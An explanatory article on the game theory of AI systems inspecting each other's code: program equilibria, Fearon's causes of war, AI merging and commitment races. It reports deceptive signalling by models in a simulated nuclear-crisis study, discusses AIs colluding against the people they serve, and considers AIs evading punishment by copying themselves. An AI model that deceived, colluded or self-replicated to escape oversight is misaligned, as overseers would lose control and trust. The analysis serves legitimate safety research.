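# Strategic consequences of mutual inspectability between advanced AI systems

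## What it means for AI systems to inspect one another

Because an AI system is software, anyone who holds a copy can read it, run it on invented situations, and compare it with another copy character by character. People and governments cannot be examined in these ways. AI systems are mutually inspectable when each can examine the internals of the others before acting. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what other parties choose, have worked on an idealised version of mutual inspectability since the 1980s. AI safety researchers have taken it up because advanced systems may come to bargain, trade and make threats on behalf of rival owners.

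*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI agents interact, attributes much of the danger to private information and the difficulty of making credible promises. An AI system that could inspect its counterpart's internal workings might avoid both problems.

### What there is to inspect

Source code, which is text in a programming language, is the simplest case. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) point out in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* that a reader can inspect it, test it and sometimes verify it formally, which means proving mathematically that it has a given property. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and most AI agents, are harder to inspect. The code that runs them is fairly short and similar from one model to the next. Nearly everything distinctive about a model is in its weights, a vast set of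 numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. No person wrote these numbers, and no one can read them the way they would read a program.

An inspector who cannot examine a system's internals can still observe its behavior by questioning it or running it in a simulation. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) states that an agent inside a good enough simulation cannot distinguish it from reality. This matters because an agent that knew it was being tested could behave well just for the test.

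Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which researchers call the chain of thought. According to *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), even the engineers who design a model often have no other way to follow its thinking, and newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down. An inspector can also examine training records, meaning the data, the settings and the saved intermediate versions of the model. These records are evidence of what the developer trained the model to do, which may be hard to recover from the finished weights.

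Evaluators classify access to an AI system as black-box, grey-box or white-box, though the meaning of grey-box varies. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), it means a limited view of the model's internal states and permission to retrain the model on one's own data. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which concerns investigations after an accident, it means access to logs, prompts and records of an agent's actions, but not to the model's internals. Black-box access is less ambiguous and means that the inspector sees only the system's inputs and outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this as typical of most outside evaluations today, so even human specialists seldom see inside the systems they examine.

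Inspection can also be one-sided. If a seller publishes the rule that picks an auction's winner, bidders can inspect that rule, but the seller can't inspect how the bidders decide. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview with Daniel Filan, the Carnegie Mellon University researcher Caspar Oesterheld said that game theory has studied this case far more than the mutual one. It is called a Stackelberg game, in which one party moves first and the other responds knowing that move. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) applies the idea to AI: one agent can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other and learn what it will do. Mutual inspection is harder to reason about because each side's behavior may depend on what it learns about the other's, which may in turn depend on its own.

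Inspection may be partial. One agent may be able to query another without seeing its weights, or may know only that the same company made them both. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, regard partial inspection as the usual situation in practice. The field's founding results instead assume full inspection, in both directions, of short and readable programs.

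### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the program that checks for a copy

Those results start from the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard model of two parties who fail to cooperate though both would gain. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gives it a computing example. Two programmers each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Suppose that opening it costs the owner 1 and is worth 3 to the other programmer. To open is to cooperate, to refuse is to defect, and the payoffs to either one of them are these:

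| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | −1 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 0 |

Each player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. If the other cooperates, defecting gets 3 instead of 2, and if the other defects, it gets 0 instead of −1. So both defect and get 0, although they would each have got 2 by cooperating. In ordinary game theory, they cannot avoid this outcome if they meet only once and cannot make binding agreements.

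In Tennenholtz's program games, each player chooses a program instead of choosing moves directly. Each program can read the other player's program, then makes moves for its owner. The idea rests on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. The submitted programs form a program equilibrium if no player can gain by replacing only their own program.

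Suppose both players submit the same short program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If the first player submitted anything else, the texts would differ and the second player's program would defect. The first player's payoff would then come from the right-hand column of the table, which gives 0 if the replacement program defects and −1 if it cooperates. Both are worse than 2, so the first player has no reason to switch, and the same is true of the second. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium, and it produces cooperation in a single meeting without a court, reputation or a second round in which to retaliate.

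A player can no longer get the 3 in the table. Getting it requires defecting while the other player cooperates, and any program written to do that has a different text from the cooperative program. Readable programs make stable cooperation possible, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium too, because if both programs always defect, whatever they read, neither player gains by changing alone.

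### What conditional commitments can sustain

The copy-checking program is an example of a conditional commitment, a binding policy whose action depends on what the other party is verifiably committed to do. Such policies are easy to write badly. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes two shops that each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. The paper avoids this problem by making each commitment depend on the other side's commitment (the text of the advertisement), not the resulting action (the price), so that every pair of commitments has a definite outcome.

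They then proved that in a two-player game, players can use voluntary conditional commitments to sustain any possible outcome that gives each of them at least as much as it could get against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff. This includes averages over several outcomes, which the players reach by a joint lottery. "Voluntary" means that each player may also decline to commit and play the game as it stands. The name "folk theorem" comes from an older result about games that the same players repeat without end. Conditional commitments sustain the same range of payoffs in a game played only once.

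The lottery matters when the parties want something they cannot divide. In one game from Kalai and colleagues, each side either fights or gives way. If both fight, each gets 2; if only one fights, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets nothing; if both give way, neither gets anything. No fixed pair of moves gives both sides more than 2, but a fair coin toss over who gives way gives each side 5 on average. The two commitments can toss that coin without a third party. Each contains a number between 0 and 1 that its owner drew at random, and the fractional part of the two numbers' sum determines who gives way. Neither owner can bias the result as long as the other draws at random. In a close variant of this game, Tennenholtz's equilibria, in which each program randomises separately, give each side at most 3⅛.

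The result covers lopsided bargains as well as fair ones. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld gives the example of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player always cooperates and the other does so 60% of the time. With the payoffs above, the first player averages 0.8 and the second 2.4. The first player accepts this because the second player's program will always defect against any other program, and 0.8 is better than 0. The theorem does not select the even split over this one. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the players still need a good deal of coordination to settle on one of the many equilibria, and they suggest that talking beforehand would usually provide it.

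### Beyond exact copies

Checking for an exact copy is a fragile way to cooperate. An extra space in one file makes both programs defect, and developers who work separately on complicated systems will not produce identical text. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" for this reason. Proof-based programs avoid the problem by cooperating if they find a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, introduced another solution, simulation-based programs, which run the other program and respond to what it does. They have a small chance of acting without simulating, so that two of them do not simulate each other forever.

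### Seeing, predicting and binding

Discussions of "transparent" AI tend to conflate three things: seeing what an agent is, predicting what it will do, and the agent being bound to do it. The differences are hard to see in the case of the copy-checking program. It treats all programs that aren't copies of itself alike, so it doesn't need to understand their code, and the rules of the program game guarantee that the program it reads is the one that plays. Outside that game, one of the three can be present without the others.

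People can read all of a program's code and still predict its behaviour wrongly. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, analyse a program that defects unless it finds, within a fixed length, a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Over several talks, they showed all of the program's few lines to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty and asked what it would do against a copy of itself. After around five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95% predicted defection, because they expected the search to run out with each program needing a proof about the other. In fact, both programs find the proof and cooperate when the length limit is large enough.

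Language models can predict what simple programs will do fairly well by reading their code. In a 2025 study, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the comments stripped and the class names masked, and 84% with every name scrambled. Models did worse on strategies that involve chance. Newer models would presumably score higher, but the test used only short scripts and one very predictable partner.

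An AI system's behavior can also be predicted without looking inside it. Hammond and colleagues note that someone can run the system many times on different inputs before relying on it. However, such trials cannot show how it will act in a situation nobody thought to try.

Transparency is different from commitment, which Hammond and colleagues define as a course of action that an actor either cannot abandon or would be significantly worse off for abandoning. An owner who shows a rival peaceable source code and then installs different code has been transparent but has not committed to anything. To rule this out, the rival needs attestation, which is evidence, usually signed by hardware, that a particular program is running on a particular machine. Economists have disagreed about whether binding an agent matters when the other side cannot see it. Katz and Shapiro argued in 1985 that secretly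 instructing an agent could not really change the outcome of a game, since the other side cannot respond to instructions it does not know about. Fershtman and Kalai argued in 1993 that it could change the payoffs drastically under a stricter notion of equilibrium.

### How far present systems are from this

Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that mutual transparency of this sort "has yet to find practical applications". That still holds in late 2026, though the theory has advanced. In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues put the proof-based branch on machine-checked foundations, but their experiments are still Prisoner's Dilemmas between small programs. The same month, the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI) opened with a £2.4 million grant to work on proofs that AI agents could offer one another. In CCTI's example of the present situation, a supplier's agent makes claims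 about the supplier's finances and emissions to a manufacturer's agent, which cannot check them, so human auditors do.

Engineers have made the most progress on verifying identity. *InterSAGE* (2026) proposes a protocol for two agents to check each other's credentials before they deal, and *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) describes Omega, a research system whose agents attach a cryptographic fingerprint of their software to their messages. A peer can use the fingerprint to identify the program it is dealing with, but the fingerprint alone does not show how that program will behave.

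The closest thing to a working program game is an experiment by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, in which language models wrote Python scripts to play for them over ten rounds. Each model read its opponent's previous script before writing its next one. Some models were told to deceive when it was advantageous, and some of their scripts included feints, but these models did not substantially outperform their opponents. Players could read the opposing script but could not inspect the model that wrote it, which could replace the script a round later.

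Writers disagree about what would happen if advanced AI systems could read one another. The most hopeful view is that mutual inspection would remove the causes of war, because parties that can see each other's strength and bind themselves to a settlement have no reason to fight over it. Others argue that conflict would survive full transparency, because two agents may read each other perfectly and still be committed to incompatible bargains, each to the one it prefers. Others worry that a readable agent invites exploitation and extortion, since anyone who knows exactly what it will concede knows what to threaten. Some writers look beyond single encounters to a multipolar world, in which several AI systems or their owners hold power and none dominates. They disagree about whether inspection would stabilize the balance of power, lead the systems to merge into a single successor, or help them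 collude against the people they are supposed to serve.

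## The view that mutual inspection removes the causes of war

The most hopeful view of mutual inspection starts from a puzzle about wars between states. War is destructive, so both sides would usually do better to agree beforehand on roughly the settlement they expect it to produce, instead of fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995), gives two main reasons why rational leaders might fail to do this. Each side may know things about its own strength or determination that the other doesn't, and have reasons to misrepresent them. Or both sides may prefer some settlement to war but be unable to trust each other to keep it. Fearon also discussed a third reason, which he found less convincing, that the sides may be fighting over something they cannot divide. People who hold the hopeful view think AI systems could overcome all three obstacles if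 they could read one another and bind themselves in ways that others can check.

### The settlement both sides should prefer

Suppose A and B are disputing a prize worth 100. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability 0.6, and the war costs each side 10. On average, fighting gives A 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 and gives B 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Both sides do better with any split that gives A between 50 and 70, such as 60 for A and 40 for B. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width, 20, equals the combined cost of the war.

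Fearon argues that a proper explanation of war has to show why the two sides could not find a settlement inside the range, or could not keep to one. Many familiar explanations look incomplete by this standard. A may expect to gain 50 by attacking, but that doesn't explain why A would turn down 60. The absence of a world government to stop A doesn't explain it either. Fearon assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the sides can divide the prize as finely as they wish.

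### Hidden strength

Now suppose that B is either strong or weak, and only B knows which. Against a strong B, A wins with probability 0.6, as before. Against a weak B, A wins with probability 0.8, so a weak B can expect only 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 from fighting. A makes a single offer, which B either accepts or answers with war. Only two offers are worth considering:

| | B is weak | B is strong |
|---|---|---|
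| **A offers B 30** | B accepts, A gets 70 | B accepts, A gets 70 |
| **A offers B 10** | B accepts, A gets 90 | B fights, A gets 50 on average |

Let *q* be the chance that B is strong. The high offer gives A 70 for certain. The low offer gives A an average of 90(1 − *q*) + 50*q*, or 90 − 40*q*, which is more than 70 whenever *q* is below one half. If *q* is one quarter, for example, the low offer is worth 80 on average, so A makes it and accepts a one-in-four chance of war. War can therefore happen without either side making a mistake. Fearon proves that, in a wide range of cases, A's best demand carries some risk of war as long as A's costs of fighting are small enough.

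A strong B would like to tell A that it is strong, but a weak B would say the same thing if that brought a better offer, so A learns nothing from the claim. In Fearon's model, announcements that involve no risk or sacrifice do not change A's demand or the risk of war. He finds the same problem in July 1914, when Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". States can make their warnings more believable by mobilizing troops or staking their reputations, but these signals work largely because they are dangerous, and they can cause the war they are meant to prevent.

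AI systems can send misleading signals too. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini through a tournament of simulated nuclear crises and compared what each model signalled with what it then did. In Claude's 21 games, its actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation. At middle levels they matched only 27% of the time, and in 70% of cases Claude went further than it had signalled. A rival that trusted Claude's signals because of its early record would often have underestimated how far it would later escalate.

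Hidden strength can also make both sides too confident. Suppose A thinks its chance of winning is 0.8, while B thinks A's chance is only 0.5. A will hold out for 70 and B for 40, so no split of 100 satisfies both. With these costs, any disagreement of more than 20 percentage points leaves no bargaining range. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects this kind of failure to be especially likely in a conflict between people and AI systems with broadly human abilities. AI capabilities are hard to measure, such a war would have no precedent, and the two sides might analyze the same evidence very differently. Some of these difficulties would also arise between two AI systems with different designs.

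Inspection would let A check whether B is strong or weak. A would then offer 30 to a strong B and 10 to a weak one, and both would accept. If one B in four is strong, A's average payoff rises from 80 to 85. The extra 5 is the expected loss from war without inspection, a one-in-four chance of losing 20. B gains nothing in this version because A makes the only offer, and where strong types are common, a weak B would prefer not to be inspected.

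Fearon's account of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 shows why governments find this kind of checking hard. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while Japan's chief of staff gave his country a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. If the Russians had known this, they might have compromised. But they had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining Japan's war plan to them would have made it less likely to work.

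Software might avoid both difficulties. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* suggests that two artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems with abilities at least as broad as a person's, could copy themselves, let the copies inspect one another, and have the copies send back only the information needed for a bargain. Hammond and colleagues point out that an AI system could also commit itself to erasing private information it had received, whereas people and organisations cannot forget at will. Japan could have shown its plan to such a system, which would have reported the odds and then erased the plan.

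Inspecting an AI system's code or weights may reveal more about its willingness to fight, which depends on its goals, than about its military strength, which may lie largely in data centers, weapons, money and allies outside the program. Fearon shows that uncertainty about willingness can cause a war even when both sides agree about strength. If everyone knows that A wins with probability 0.6, but A doesn't know whether B's cost of fighting is 10 or 30, the payoffs in the table stay the same, with the high-cost B in place of the weak one. An inspector who could read in B's goals how it weighs losses against the prize would remove this uncertainty without having to count weapons.

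### Settlements that neither side can trust

A and B can know everything about each other and still go to war. Suppose they are disputing a prize worth 100, and war would cost each side 10. A's chance of winning is 0.6 this year, but B is growing, and both sides know that A's chance will fall to 0.3 next year. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the prize pays out only next year, according to the split in force then. Next year, war would give A 20 and B 60 on average, so any settlement would give A between 20 and 40. War this year would give A 50 on average, so A attacks now.

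Both sides would have preferred a treaty that gave A 60 instead of 50 and B 40 instead of 30. B would gladly sign it this year, but A knows that next year B will be strong enough to insist on new terms. Fearon stresses that A need not fear an attack at all in a preventive war of this kind. A fights to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept later.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a general condition for such wars. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts in one step by more than the bargaining surplus, which is the total to be divided minus what each side could secure by fighting. In the example, the surplus this year is 100 − 50 − 30 = 20, and the amount A could secure by fighting falls by 30. If A's chance of winning had fallen only to 0.5, next year's settlements would have given A between 40 and 60, and some of them would have been better for A than fighting now.

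An advantage to whoever attacks first can cause the same problem even when nothing changes over time. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a shootout but would most like to shoot the other in the back. A sheriff could keep the peace between them, but states have no such authority above them. Suppose that A's chance of winning is 0.75 if A strikes first and 0.45 if B does. Striking first is then worth 65 to A and 45 to B. Those add up to 110, which is more than the whole prize, so no way of dividing it removes the temptation for both.

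Powell's evidence suggests that these problems matter at least as much as hidden information. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 lasted at least ten. After a few years of fighting, the two sides usually have an accurate picture of each other's abilities and determination, so ignorance poorly explains why they keep fighting. Powell also discusses Britain before the Second World War, where learning more about Hitler brought war closer because it made British leaders more confident that no concession they were willing to make would satisfy him. Inspection that only showed AI systems what the others were like could have the same effect.

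Rapid progress in AI could produce unusually large shifts in power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to countries racing to build advanced systems, and concludes that hidden information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of war before the race is over. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) looks for ways a country whose AI would let it overpower others could reassure them. One proposal is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model specification, the document in which a developer sets out how its AI should behave. The paper lists two unsolved obstacles. Training doesn't always make a system follow its specification, and countries lack ways to show one another that their systems comply.

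The hopeful view depends on inspection making commitments binding as well as making systems visible. In the example, B could adopt a program that leaves A's share at 60 however strong B becomes, as long as A does not attack. If A can read that program and be sure that B will keep running it, A gains nothing from a preventive war. The gunslingers' problem has a similar solution, in which each side adopts a program that never strikes first as long as the other side's program doesn't either.

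Kalai and colleagues' theorem on conditional commitments gives this argument a formal basis. Clifton uses it to show that when rational agents know everything relevant about each other, can commit conditionally, and can draw lots together, they have at least one efficient equilibrium. They may still fail to reach it if they commit to incompatible demands.

### Prizes that come in one piece

Fearon's third explanation applies when the sides cannot share the prize, as when two princes claim one throne. Whoever gives way gets nothing, so A would rather fight for an average of 50 and B for an average of 30. Fearon doubts that many disputes are like this. Most involve several issues, one side can usually pay the other, and the parties can take turns or draw lots. He notes that Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts without a war.

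Powell argues that indivisible prizes are just another commitment problem. War over a throne is already a lottery, but one that does great damage to both sides. If the throne is worth 100 to each side, A and B could instead draw lots, with A winning with probability 0.6. The draw would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B, which is 10 more for each than fighting. But A cannot commit to accepting a loss, because after losing the draw it would have nothing and could still start the war and expect 50.

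Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written about cooperation between AI systems since the 2000s, used a similar example to argue against the idea that war happens only when two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose everyone knows that country A would conquer country B with probability 0.9, and that the war would cost each side $1 trillion. If they could enforce agreements, they could roll a ten-sided die instead, let A take over B on nine of the ten faces, and save $1 trillion each. Without enforcement, A would invade if it lost the roll. B would then be much worse off for having agreed to the roll, because its chance of being taken over would rise from 90% to 99% (90% from the roll, plus 90% of the remaining 10% from the war). B could instead offer to surrender immediately in return for compensation for its 10% chance of avoiding conquest, but A could take the compensation back after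 the takeover.

Two readable programs could make the roll binding by using the joint lottery that Kalai and colleagues describe. Each program would also have to include an instruction to accept the result, and each side would have to check that instruction before the draw.

### Merging instead of signing a treaty

A treaty between two AI systems leaves both in existence, with their own resources and possibly their own reasons to break it. Merging would replace them with a single successor. An early version of this idea, *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008), compared AI systems with companies. Two companies that want to work together can trade, but then they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each side has private information. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to keep everyone in the larger company working for its owners. Dai suggested that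 AI systems could avoid this last problem by building a third AI to pursue a weighted average of their goals, checking its design as they built it, and then handing over all their information and assets. Dai thought this would probably be easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

Dai's proposal assumes that each AI has a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome by how much the AI wants it. Dai would average the two functions, weighting each by its side's bargaining power, and would also average the two sides' beliefs about the world where they differ.

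In the example of A and B, if both sides value every unit of the prize equally, no choice of weights in the average makes the successor prefer a 60–40 split. If A's share has a weight of 0.6 and B's has a weight of 0.4, every unit scores higher in A's hands, so the successor gives A all 100. With equal weights, it has no preference about how the prize is divided. A and B can get around this by choosing the weights at random, building a successor that serves A with probability 0.6 and one that serves B with probability 0.4. This is the same lottery as before, except that the losing side can't restart the war because it has given up everything it would fight with.

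Writers often call such a deal a "value handshake", though the term's meaning varies. *Value handshakes*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, defines it as a form of trade between superintelligences and quotes an example from the writer Scott Alexander. An AI from Earth that wants to turn the universe into paperclips meets an alien AI that wants thumbtacks. If they fight, each risks destruction, both divert resources from what they want to make, and even the winner may end up too weak to resist a third party. *What is a "value handshake"?* describes two possible deals, in which the AIs either divide the universe in proportion to their strength or, if their goals are compatible, merge. In Clifton's version, the successor's goal is to carry out the treaty, so it doesn't have to average anyone's goals.

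That last version could solve the problem of preventive war. A and B would build a successor that gives A 60 and B 40, then transfer the prize and their forces to it. B would never become strong enough to reopen the settlement, because its growth would belong to the successor. However, Clifton warns that AI systems might become able to start destructive wars some time before they can design successors or examine an opponent's inner workings. In that period they might be little better than people at solving these problems.

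### Agreeing on a settlement and enforcing it

Merging and binding programs both make it easier to keep an agreement, but the parties still have to reach one. In the running example, every split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than war, but A wants to get 70 and B wants A to get 50. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) describes almost all cooperation between states as a problem of first bargaining over which of many possible deals to adopt and then enforcing it.

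Some people who expect advanced AI systems to cooperate believe that bargaining over a deal will be harder than enforcing it. On this view, reading source code and jointly building a successor are different ways to enforce a deal, and they allow much the same set of outcomes. Choosing among those outcomes is harder because nobody has found a generally accepted rule for what is fair, or even for how to distinguish hard bargaining from extortion.

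Dai thinks that enforcement is usually the larger obstacle in human affairs. Large companies lose a great deal to shirking, office politics and the cost of supervising people, because no one can enforce an agreement to stop. Academics are rewarded more for publishing papers than for working on the most important problems, mainly, Dai thinks, because papers are easier to count. If Dai is right, AI systems that solved only the enforcement problem would still remove most of the difficulty of coordination. The opposing examples are children fighting over a toy, couples arguing about the dishes, and wars, where the dispute is about who gets what.

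Inspection might help with bargaining too. Dai suggests that AI systems with access to their own utility functions could use formal bargaining rules, which compute a settlement from both sides' utility functions. The best-known rule, by the mathematician John Nash, gives the split that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. For A and B, that is 60–40. But both sides would have to agree to use the rule, and A may refuse if it thinks it can hold out for 69.

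Fearon's 1998 paper gives a reason to think that better enforcement could make agreement harder to reach. States that expect to deal with each other for a long time have more reason to keep their agreements, because cheating would lose them future cooperation. But they also have more reason to hold out for good terms, since they will have to live with those terms for longer. Suppose A and B divide a new prize every year. If they could renegotiate each time, A would lose 10 by settling for 55 instead of 65. If the first settlement were binding for a century, A would lose 10 every year. A perfectly enforceable treaty between AI systems might last much longer than a century.

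### Why AI systems might coordinate better than people

One objection to merging is that advanced AI systems may not have explicit utility functions. Even if a system behaves as though it were maximizing a utility function, that function may be spread through a neural network in a form nobody can write down. Today's leading systems are neural networks, and their developers did not write a utility function into them.

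Dai replies that AI systems wouldn't need to write their goals down, only to find the parts of their networks that encode them. Two systems could then build a successor that optimizes a weighted average of those parts' outputs, though they would probably have to look inside the parts to agree on the weights. If a system's goals were too entangled with the rest of it to be separated, Dai expects that nearly as intelligent systems with separable goals would outcompete it because they could merge. But if separating a system's goals from the rest of it made the system much less capable, the advantage of merging might not make up for the loss.

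Dai also makes a more general argument that doesn't depend on utility functions or merging. Biological evolution has produced only a small part of the range of possible minds. AI designers, or later selection among AI systems, will be able to search much more of it, and some of the minds they could find would be far better than people at coordinating. Because coordination brings a large competitive advantage, designers and selection will both favor those minds. This is probably the strongest case for the hopeful view, because it doesn't require any particular mechanism to work. It is also vague about timing, and would hold even if such minds appeared only after a long period of conflict.

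Critics question whether coordination is always an advantage. In evolution, an organism that benefits from cooperation without contributing often does better than the cooperators around it, which is one reason aggression persists. Dai answers that the argument concerns cooperation with a mechanism that ensures it is mutual, and mutual inspection would be one such mechanism. Few systems would cooperate with a free rider if they could all inspect it.

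Other differences between people and software could make cooperation harder for AI systems. A program that broke an agreement might escape punishment by copying itself to machines all over the world, whereas a person has a body, which makes hiding difficult. AI systems could also differ in their goals and ways of thinking much more than people do, which would make it harder for them to predict one another.

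Judging from history, groups can become much better at coordinating without becoming peaceful toward one another. Farming societies raised armies that bands of hunter-gatherers could not match, and used them against other farming societies. The European powers divided most of Africa among themselves in the late nineteenth century without going to war with each other over it, but they went to war with each other in Europe in 1914.

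## The view that conflict survives full transparency

Two AI systems could understand each other perfectly, be able to bind themselves to any promise, and still fight a war that both would rather have avoided. Clifton, who suggested that AI systems could let copies of themselves inspect one another, also explains in detail how this could happen. Clifton calls a conflict costly if everyone involved would have preferred some other outcome, and asks how agents that always choose the action with the best average result, given their beliefs, could end up in one.

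Half of the causes of conflict on Clifton's list come from Fearon: hidden information, promises that neither side can trust, and prizes that the sides can neither divide nor draw lots for. The other half could remain even if inspection and binding commitments removed all of these. First, agents may settle into one stable pattern when another would be better for everyone, like two hunters who each chase a hare because neither expects the other to help with a stag. Second, they may aim for different good settlements and end up in conflict. Third, an agent may refuse to cooperate with anyone because it suspects that others punish programs that cooperate conditionally and leave alone those that always defect. Clifton finds the third case implausible and worries most about the second.

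The argument that the list is complete, apart from some far-fetched cases, is informal. Once Fearon's causes are gone, Kalai and colleagues' theorem guarantees that an efficient equilibrium exists. If agents fight anyway, either they are in a bad equilibrium, or they do not know what the others will do and so are not in equilibrium.

### Why the tools for peace may come too late

Inspection and binding commitments can remove Fearon's causes only if AI systems have both in time. Clifton gives three reasons why they might not. An AI system that others cannot read may be able to design a readable successor, but the work could be slow and difficult, and a rival that skipped it might gain a decisive lead. The pressure to skip this work would be strongest early on, when several systems are advancing at once. The ability to start destructive wars may also arrive before the means of avoiding them.

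The remaining reason, which would apply even to very advanced systems, is that a system's willingness to fight may depend on so many interacting factors that no summary can capture it. A rival could then learn how the system would respond to an ultimatum only by running computationally intensive simulations of it, and would still have to check that it was simulating the actual system. Clifton has in mind complex AI civilizations in the far future.

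Partial progress could even make conflict worse. If AI systems became somewhat better at making credible threats, they might make more of them, and would then have to carry some out.

### Two demands for 60

Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of a resource, and each can commit to demanding either 60 or 40. If the demands total no more than 100, each gets what it asked for. If both demand 60, they fight, and each is left with 10.

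| | B demands 40 | B demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands 40** | A gets 40, B gets 40 | A gets 40, B gets 60 |
| **A demands 60** | A gets 60, B gets 40 | A gets 10, B gets 10 |

Demanding 40 gives A 40 for certain. If A assigns probability *p* to B demanding 60, then demanding 60 gives A an average of 60(1 − *p*) + 10*p*, or 60 − 50*p*, which is more than 40 whenever *p* is below 0.4. If A thinks B is only 10% likely to demand 60, it expects 55 from demanding 60, so it locks in that demand. B may reason the same way about A, in which case both demand 60 and they fight.

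Neither side in this example has hidden its strength or broken a promise. They could still fight even if each knew how often the other demands 60. If each side demands 60 40% of the time, and both know this, neither can gain by changing its behavior, and they fight 16% of the time.

Letting the two sides' programs read each other does not rule out conflict, because each side has to choose its program before it knows the other's. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, show this with two AI assistants that are scheduling a meeting. The same reasoning applies to the table above. Suppose A expects B's program to accept 40 from an opponent that always demands 60, and to demand 60 from everyone else. A's best response is a program that always demands 60. If B expects the same of A, both submit that program, and the two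 programs fight even though each reads the other without error.

### The delay between committing and verifying

If B could see A's commitment the moment A made it, B would settle for 40, because the alternative is 10. In practice, verification would take time. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a British charity that works to prevent extreme suffering caused by advanced AI, describes in its 2026 research agenda how two AI systems could each lock a successor into demanding 60% before either had verified what the other did.

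DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) divides bargaining between AI systems into two stages, before and after both sides know which program the other has committed to. Each side makes its dangerous choices in the first stage, so inspection can reveal a conflict too late to prevent it.

Faster inspection would shorten the delay, but the two sides may not want that. In DiGiovanni's model, an agent can block itself from learning about the other's commitments. If B knows that A cannot see its demand, B cannot use it to push A down to 40, so B has less reason to commit to 60. But B can block itself for the same reason, and then each side commits without knowing what the other has committed to.

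### Demands that give way

A could prevent the fight by demanding 60 but dropping to 40 if it verifies that B has also locked in 60. But B would then do best by locking in 60, whereas it would do best by asking for 40 if A's demand were firm. If other demands are possible and A's program lowers its demand in response to any of them, B could ask for 85, since A would still prefer the remaining 15 to the 10 it would get from fighting. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that AI systems might foresee this and keep their demands unconditional.

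The repair recreates the original game. Suppose each side can make either a firm or a withdrawable demand for 60, and two withdrawable demands both drop to 40. A withdrawable demand gives A 40 whatever B does, while a firm demand gives A 60 if B's is withdrawable and 10 if B's is firm. These are the payoffs in the table, so A again does better by being firm whenever B is less than 40% likely to be firm. If two withdrawable demands led to an even split instead, the threshold would fall to 25%.

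One remedy Clifton mentions is a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, for agents with different ideas of fairness. Suppose A thinks B's fair share is 50, B demands 60, and a fight would leave B with 10. A could give way slightly less than 80% of the time and fight otherwise. B would then average just under 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 50, so it would gain nothing by demanding more than A thinks is fair. If B did so anyway, they would still fight about one time in five.

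### Commitment races

In the 60/40 example, an agent that commits first and lets the other see it gets 60. Both agents therefore want to commit as early as possible, a situation that writers on AI call a commitment race. The advantage depends on the order in which the agents learn about each other. An agent that works out what its rival will commit to before making its own commitment is in the position of the second mover. Thinking carefully about a rival can therefore be a disadvantage, and agents may commit to policies before they understand the consequences.

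Even a commitment meant as a defense can lead to conflict. Suppose two AI systems, A and B, each commit early on to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share, and only later meet to divide 100 units of computing power. Without a deal, both get nothing, and B has no use for more than 50 units. A judges fairness by the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, so A would receive about 67 units and B about 33. B uses Nash's rule, which gives each of them 50. Each system therefore sees the other's demand as unfair and has already committed to punishing it.

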